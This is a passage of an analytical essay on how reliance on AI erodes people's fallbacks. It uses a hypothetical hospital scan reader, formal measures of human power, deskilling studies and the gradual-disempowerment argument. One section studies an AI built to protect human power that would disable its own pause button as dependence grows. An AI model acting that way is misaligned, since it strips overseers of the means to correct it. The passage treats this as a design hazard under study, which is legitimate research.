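which gives 0.86, 0.44, 0.21 and 0.06 bits. At stage 0 the hospital has nearly one full binary choice, to use the AI or do without it. By stage 3 it has almost no choice, even though its scans are still read every week. An exponent of 1 would give 0.93, 0.68, 0.49 and 0.26 bits, so the preference for reliability makes the decline steeper.

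Using this measure doesn't require predicting whether the hospital would yield to a demand, but the result still depends on which goals are included. Only someone already concerned about dependence would include "scan read without the AI", since most patients just want the scan read, with or without the AI.

Heitzig and Potham require that every possible state belong to some goal, and one of their alternatives makes each state a separate goal. Under the full description, the goals then include independence from the AI, because "a fallback read the scan" is one of the states. But they also include "a scan is waiting", "the AI read the scan" and "nobody read the scan", which the hospital can attain with certainty at any stage. Individual power, again without discounting, becomes $\log_2(3 + p^2)$ and falls only from 1.93 to 1.60 bits. Every extra goal that the losses don't affect makes the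 decline smaller, just as extra screensavers could inflate the AI's POWER.

### Whether events show what the hospital wanted

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this measure of human power with empowerment. They place a third quantity between the two, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happened. If people with different goals always ended up with the same outcomes, the observer would learn nothing about their goals, and goal revelation would be zero.

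Their main theorem ranks the quantities. A person's goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so events can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey. The actions can't convey more than the capacity of the channel, which is the person's empowerment. Individual power sets a minimum for goal revelation, because if people usually attain their goals, an observer can usually guess the goal from the result.

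The theorem's minimum requires goals that exclude one another, so let the hospital's two goals be "the AI reads the scan" and "a fallback reads the scan", and let each be equally likely. The capabilities are still 1 and $p$, and individual power is the same as before. With $h$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no event, the minimum works out as

$$B = 1 - h\!\left(\frac{1-p^2}{2}\right)$$

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
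|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's leverage (points) | 10 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Capability for "scan read", AI serving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capability for "scan read", AI withdrawn | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Individual power, two goals (bits) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Minimum goal revelation (bits) | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Actual goal revelation (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hospital's empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

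Actual goal revelation stays at 1 bit under the full description, because the result reveals the hospital's goal even when the hospital fails. If the AI read the scan, the hospital wanted it to. If a fallback read it or nobody did, the hospital was trying to manage without the AI. The hospital's empowerment also stays at 1 bit, because the result always shows whether it chose the AI or the fallback. While the AI keeps serving, only the two rows that depend on whether the hospital succeeds show the losses. This agrees with the conclusion in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues that guarantees about human power have to start from attainment.

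They also show that a person can have high empowerment without being able to attain any of their goals. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot chooses whether the person can flip seven switches unrelated to the goals or pursue the goals. The switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of attaining any goal, while the helpful setup gives 3.70 bits and makes every goal attainable. A supplier could similarly raise the hospital's empowerment by filling the scan reader's menus with display settings, even as the hospital's fallbacks disappeared.

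That example was designed to be extreme. In random environments without such irrelevant choices, the quantities rose and fell together to a fair extent, but empowerment and goal revelation had the same best state only 57.8% of the time. Goal revelation and its minimum had the same best state 41.8% of the time.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second minimum, which an analyst can estimate from records even when goals overlap. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would satisfy a goal by chance. For the overlapping goals "scan read" and "scan read without the AI", the hospital's success rate falls from 95% to 60% over the four stages if it pursues each goal half the time. The minimum is 0.29, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.19 bits, so it falls when the rival exits but hardly changes after that. If the hospital uses the AI every week,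 its records, like the AI's own logs, contain no attempts to manage without it.

### If the AI itself protects human power

Heitzig and Potham intend their measure as an objective for AI systems, so how it treats dependence would affect what those systems do. One effect is an incentive to make binding commitments. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of their work, people plan as if the AI will take the worst action its commitments allow, but the measure scores their power by what the AI actually does. Heitzig and Potham assume this pessimism for the incentive it creates, not for realism.

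Suppose the hospital has to decide on Monday where to send a scan and can't change its mind that week. Without a commitment from the AI, it plans for an idle AI and uses its fallback, so its capability for "scan read" is $p$. If the AI binds itself to read whatever the hospital sends, capability rises to 1. Depending on the stage, the gain is 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, which equals the AI's leverage divided by 100. So an AI with this objective would have most reason to give up its ability to withdraw when that ability gives it the most leverage. While it lasted, the commitment would also end that leverage, because the AI's side would have nothing left to withhold.

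The objective can also work against human control. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that can enable or disable its own pause button. It usually leaves the button enabled, but disables it if people are too likely to press it or would lose too much power while the AI was off. With the goals "scan read" and "scan read without the AI", a pause would reduce the hospital's power by 0.16 bits at stage 0, and by 0.92, 1.86 and 3.70 bits at stages 1, 2 and 3. As the hospital loses its fallbacks, an AI built to protect the hospital's power has more reason to stop it from pressing the button. A pause would do more harm at stage 3, but disabling the button would also remove the hospital's means of correcting the AI when a mistake would be hardest to absorb.

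To discourage such dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as though it might break down at any step. If the AI has a 10% chance of being out of action in a given week, the hospital's capability for "scan read" is $0.9 + 0.1p$, which gives 0.99, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92. The AI would have some reason to preserve the fallbacks, which it lacks if it expects to work forever. The incentive is small, because losing all three fallbacks lowers capability by only 0.07. With a more realistic 1% chance of a breakdown, the drop would be 0.007, and a modest saving elsewhere could outweigh it.

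## Evidence that fallbacks shrink while the system relied on stays the same

The hospital example uses hypothetical figures, so it can't show whether people really lose their fallbacks. A real case would match it if people did worse without the system than they used to, the system itself had not changed, and people then put up with worse terms to keep it. Researchers have recently done a fair amount of work on how people perform without AI, but evidence about the terms they accept is much harder to find.

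### Colonoscopy without AI

The best-known field study is of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for detecting adenomas. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies done before the AI was introduced.

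In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI support was introduced. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average, so they had already learned the skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

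The doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the hospital's staff lost a fifth of their skill, they would read about 47 scans in 100 instead of 60, a much smaller drop than the example's fall to 20. With the rival gone, the AI's leverage would rise from 40 points to 53. This comparison is rough, because a detection rate is not the share of scans read correctly, and the confidence interval runs from about 38 scans to 57.

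The Polish centres used one AI system throughout, so a change of product can't explain the drop in doctors' unaided detection rate. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, about 3 points above their unaided rate in the same months but 3 points below their unaided rate before the AI arrived. Taken at face value, giving up the AI would have lost a centre nothing at the start but 3 points a few months later, entirely because the doctors' unaided detection had declined. These differences are small enough to be chance, however, and the rate with AI did not differ significantly from the rate before it.

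Budzyń and colleagues raise a related doubt about earlier trials, in which AI improved detection. If the doctors in the comparison group also use AI on other days, part of the measured benefit may come from their own loss of skill rather than from the AI improving on what they could do before. The whole difference still measures how dependent a hospital is on the AI, since it is what the hospital would lose by switching the AI off tomorrow.

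### Other explanations for the drop

The Polish study is observational, and it compares two periods that differed in more than the AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres with room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men. The result held after adjusting for age and sex, but the patients may also have differed in unrecorded ways. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

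Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Doctors who hurried would find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. It is also unclear whether the patients who went without AI in the second period were chosen at random. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advises caution about concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

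*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another published objection, that two other measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which stayed at about 0.06 per patient, is more reassuring. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the study was too small to rule out a fall of nearly half.

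*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that findings of this kind do not establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts. That seems right, though the Polish result is still a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere.

### A trial that removed the AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of how doctors perform after AI is taken away. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and the researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

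The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before using the AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate, if the two measures are comparable. They may not be, because the Norwegian data would not show a decline limited to spotting very small growths.

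The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and doctors at that point in their careers normally improve, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues think the two results may be compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may therefore fade once the AI is gone. They cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, though ordinary learning over those three years could again have hidden a loss.

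A temporary decline would matter much less to the hospital than a permanent one. Say the staff can read only 47 scans a week when the AI stops, and climb steadily back to 60 over ten weeks. The decline then means about 65 fewer scans in total. If the staff never recovered, they would read 13 fewer scans every week, or 676 fewer in a year. A supplier that threatened to stop for a week or two would have almost the same leverage in both cases, but a threat to stop for good would be considerably weaker if the staff could recover.

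### Learning a skill with AI help

Staff eventually retire, so their value as a fallback also depends on whether newcomers learn the work. AI can give newcomers less practice. In a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. This clearly benefits patients, but it leaves fewer images for people to learn on.

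Most controlled studies of learning with AI concern programming or school subjects. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers write code using an unfamiliar library, with or without an AI assistant, and then take a quiz. According to Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, the engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. They scored lower on the quiz, and the largest gap was in finding errors, a skill they would need to check an AI's work. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

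In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Half could ask an AI model beside the problems for the answers. The researchers then removed the model without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Two smaller studies had similar results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles, and *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 participants' recall of a line of code they had submitted two days earlier.

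| Later test, without AI | Earlier AI help | No earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz on a new programming library | 50% | 67% |
| Fraction problems solved, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fraction problems solved, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Logic puzzle items correct per minute | 3.42 | 3.86 |
| Accurate recall of own code after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |

The second fractions experiment is the more reliable of the two. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but the AI could solve those problems for people who were weak at fractions. The AI group may therefore have kept more weak participants. In the second, the researchers fixed this by testing participants before anyone had access to the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The puzzle result has a similar weakness, because participants chose whether to ask for help, and those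 who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often. In the code study, the group without AI spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, so its members may have remembered more simply because they had worked on it longer.

Using an AI for 10 or 15 minutes probably does not make anyone forget how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues think people come to expect immediate answers and then give up sooner, although the difference in giving up was not significant in the second experiment. Participants got the same pay for right and wrong answers, whereas a hospital's staff would probably try harder if the AI stopped and patients were waiting. An experiment like this may therefore overstate how much worse the staff would do. Extra effort would help less for engineers who have never learned the library.

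### How the help is given

The results also depend on what the AI does for the learner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than a group without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did even better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than those of the group without AI.

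Some studies find no harm, or a benefit. In a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards. By contrast, Fan reports a trial by Barcaui in which students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later.

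Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't justify claims about whole populations in either direction. The trials measure unaided ability only in small groups, and AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations but contain no tests of that ability. Rismanchian and colleagues studied one exception, a learning platform with built-in tests, using 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that it could solve, and their scores fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. A school that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have thought its students were improving. A hospital makes the same mistake if it judges its staff by work they do with the AI.

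### Detecting a loss in practice

A hospital could avoid this mistake by testing its staff without the AI, but the test would need to be large. If it tested them on 100 scans before adopting the AI and another 100 a year later, a fall from 60 correct to 47 would not quite be statistically significant. With about 300 scans each time, the hospital would detect a real fall of this size roughly nine times in ten.

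*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who check an AI's work for errors. In its worked example, a 200-case test has a margin of error about twice as large as the decline expected in one period. It also proposes a way to find the cause of a decline, which before-and-after comparisons can't do. An organisation would introduce the AI tool to its teams in random order and test them without it at intervals. It could then compare teams that already had the tool with teams still waiting for it, since a general trend or a change in the mix of cases would affect both. Separately assigning extra training at random would show whether practice prevents the decline.

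### When a supplier leaves

In a clear recent case of a supplier's exit, OpenAI decided in August 2026 to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor's position can get worse even if the models stay the same.

When OpenAI leaves, the suppliers that remain gain leverage over Cursor, as the scan reader's supplier did when its rival closed. OpenAI gains none, because it can threaten to withdraw only before it leaves.

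How much leverage an AI system gains when a rival leaves the market depends on how good the remaining alternatives are. If a hospital can choose between three systems that would read 100, 95 and 90 of its scans, the best has a leverage of 5 points. The other two have none, because losing either one would leave the hospital no worse off. If the middle system leaves, the best one's leverage rises to 10 points. If the best one leaves instead, the middle system's leverage rises to 5. These changes are small compared with the 30 points in the original example, where the rival's exit left the hospital with nothing better than its own staff.

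A supplier's exit also affects its customers' customers, but less directly. A programmer who used OpenAI's models through Cursor can still get them elsewhere, but loses the convenience of using them in Cursor. Cursor loses a supplier, which may weaken its position with its paying customers.

The decision to end access is not evidence that Cursor then accepted worse terms from anyone. Showing that would require comparing Cursor's prices and contract conditions with its remaining suppliers before and after access ended, and accounting for improvements in those suppliers' models.

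### When a backup closes

Loran-C, a network of radio transmitters on land that ships and aircraft could use to find their position, was a backup for GPS. The United States ended its Loran-C service in 2010 and kept GPS running. A ship that had carried receivers for both could then no longer fall back on that service if it lost the GPS signal, even though GPS worked as well as before.

But GPS is free to civilian users, so there was no price to raise. The loss of Loran-C may have made users more dependent on GPS without worsening the terms on which they received it. Its closure also differs from that of the hospital's regional centre, because the US government ran both navigation systems and closed one itself, while the centre has no connection with the AI's supplier. An organisation that controls both a service and its backup can increase its own leverage by closing the backup, whether or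 not it means to.

### The missing link to worse terms

None of these studies or cases links the loss of a fallback to worse terms. The colonoscopy study measured detection, not what the centres paid for the AI or agreed to in their contracts. The learning experiments had no supplier who could ask for anything. The idea that people concede more when their alternatives get worse still rests on bargaining theory and laboratory experiments.

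This gap in the evidence does not show that terms stay the same. Contracts are often confidential, and a supplier may not use its leverage for years. Terms can also get worse without a change in price, such as when a hospital agrees to share more data or accepts slower support. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some fallbacks can shrink, but it is not yet enough to estimate what suppliers gain as a result.

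### Fallbacks that survive

Some customers can still easily stop using an AI system. Zhou describes a three-month trial of a colonoscopy AI at Stanford, where doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients when they used the system and 41.8% when they did not. The difference was not significant, and the unit did not keep the system. The supplier had no leverage over the unit because its doctors did equally well without the system.

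For general-purpose AI, customers also have open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to download and run. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these were about four months behind the leading models. A supplier can't withdraw a copy that a customer has already downloaded. If a customer could manage with what the leading models could do four months ago, it has a good fallback. No supplier can then demand much more than those four months of progress are worth to the customer.

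This is the strongest evidence against a general claim that reliance on AI gives suppliers growing leverage, but it applies less well to specialised work. A hospital would need suitable hardware, people to run the model, and evidence that it reads scans safely. Until the hospital had tested all this, it would be risky to count on the model as a fallback. The lag could also grow if developers stopped publishing their best models, although copies already in use would keep working.

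### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that a similar loss could happen to humanity as a whole. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Citizens can vote and consumers can refuse to buy, but governments and companies also rely on people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI does that work instead, this reason disappears. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

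In Emerson's terms, the state depends less on its citizens because it has gained an alternative to them, while the hospital loses its own alternatives. Both changes weaken people's position, but the one Kulveit and colleagues describe requires AI to become capable of replacing human work, so the AI's abilities do not stay fixed. They also argue that the changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics, and the resulting policies can make it easier to replace more people.

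Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers have less reason to invest in the skills for it, even before the AI can do the work. They call this "anticipatory disinvestment." The hospital's decision to stop training its staff could be an example. A fallback might then disappear because of a forecast, and it would still be gone if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

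This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of lost influence. The economic figures from Kulveit and colleagues describe how much the economy still relies on people. For instance, labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Anticipatory disinvestment is easier to test than the larger claim, and Fan cites early studies that found firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff. That could leave fewer experienced people later, but it doesn't show that anyone has yet lost control over an AI system or its supplier.

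*Gradual Disempowerment* also treats the eventual loss as effectively irreversible, which needs further argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The Norwegian doctors are a small example of people who could still work without the AI, since they did about as well after it was gone as before it came.
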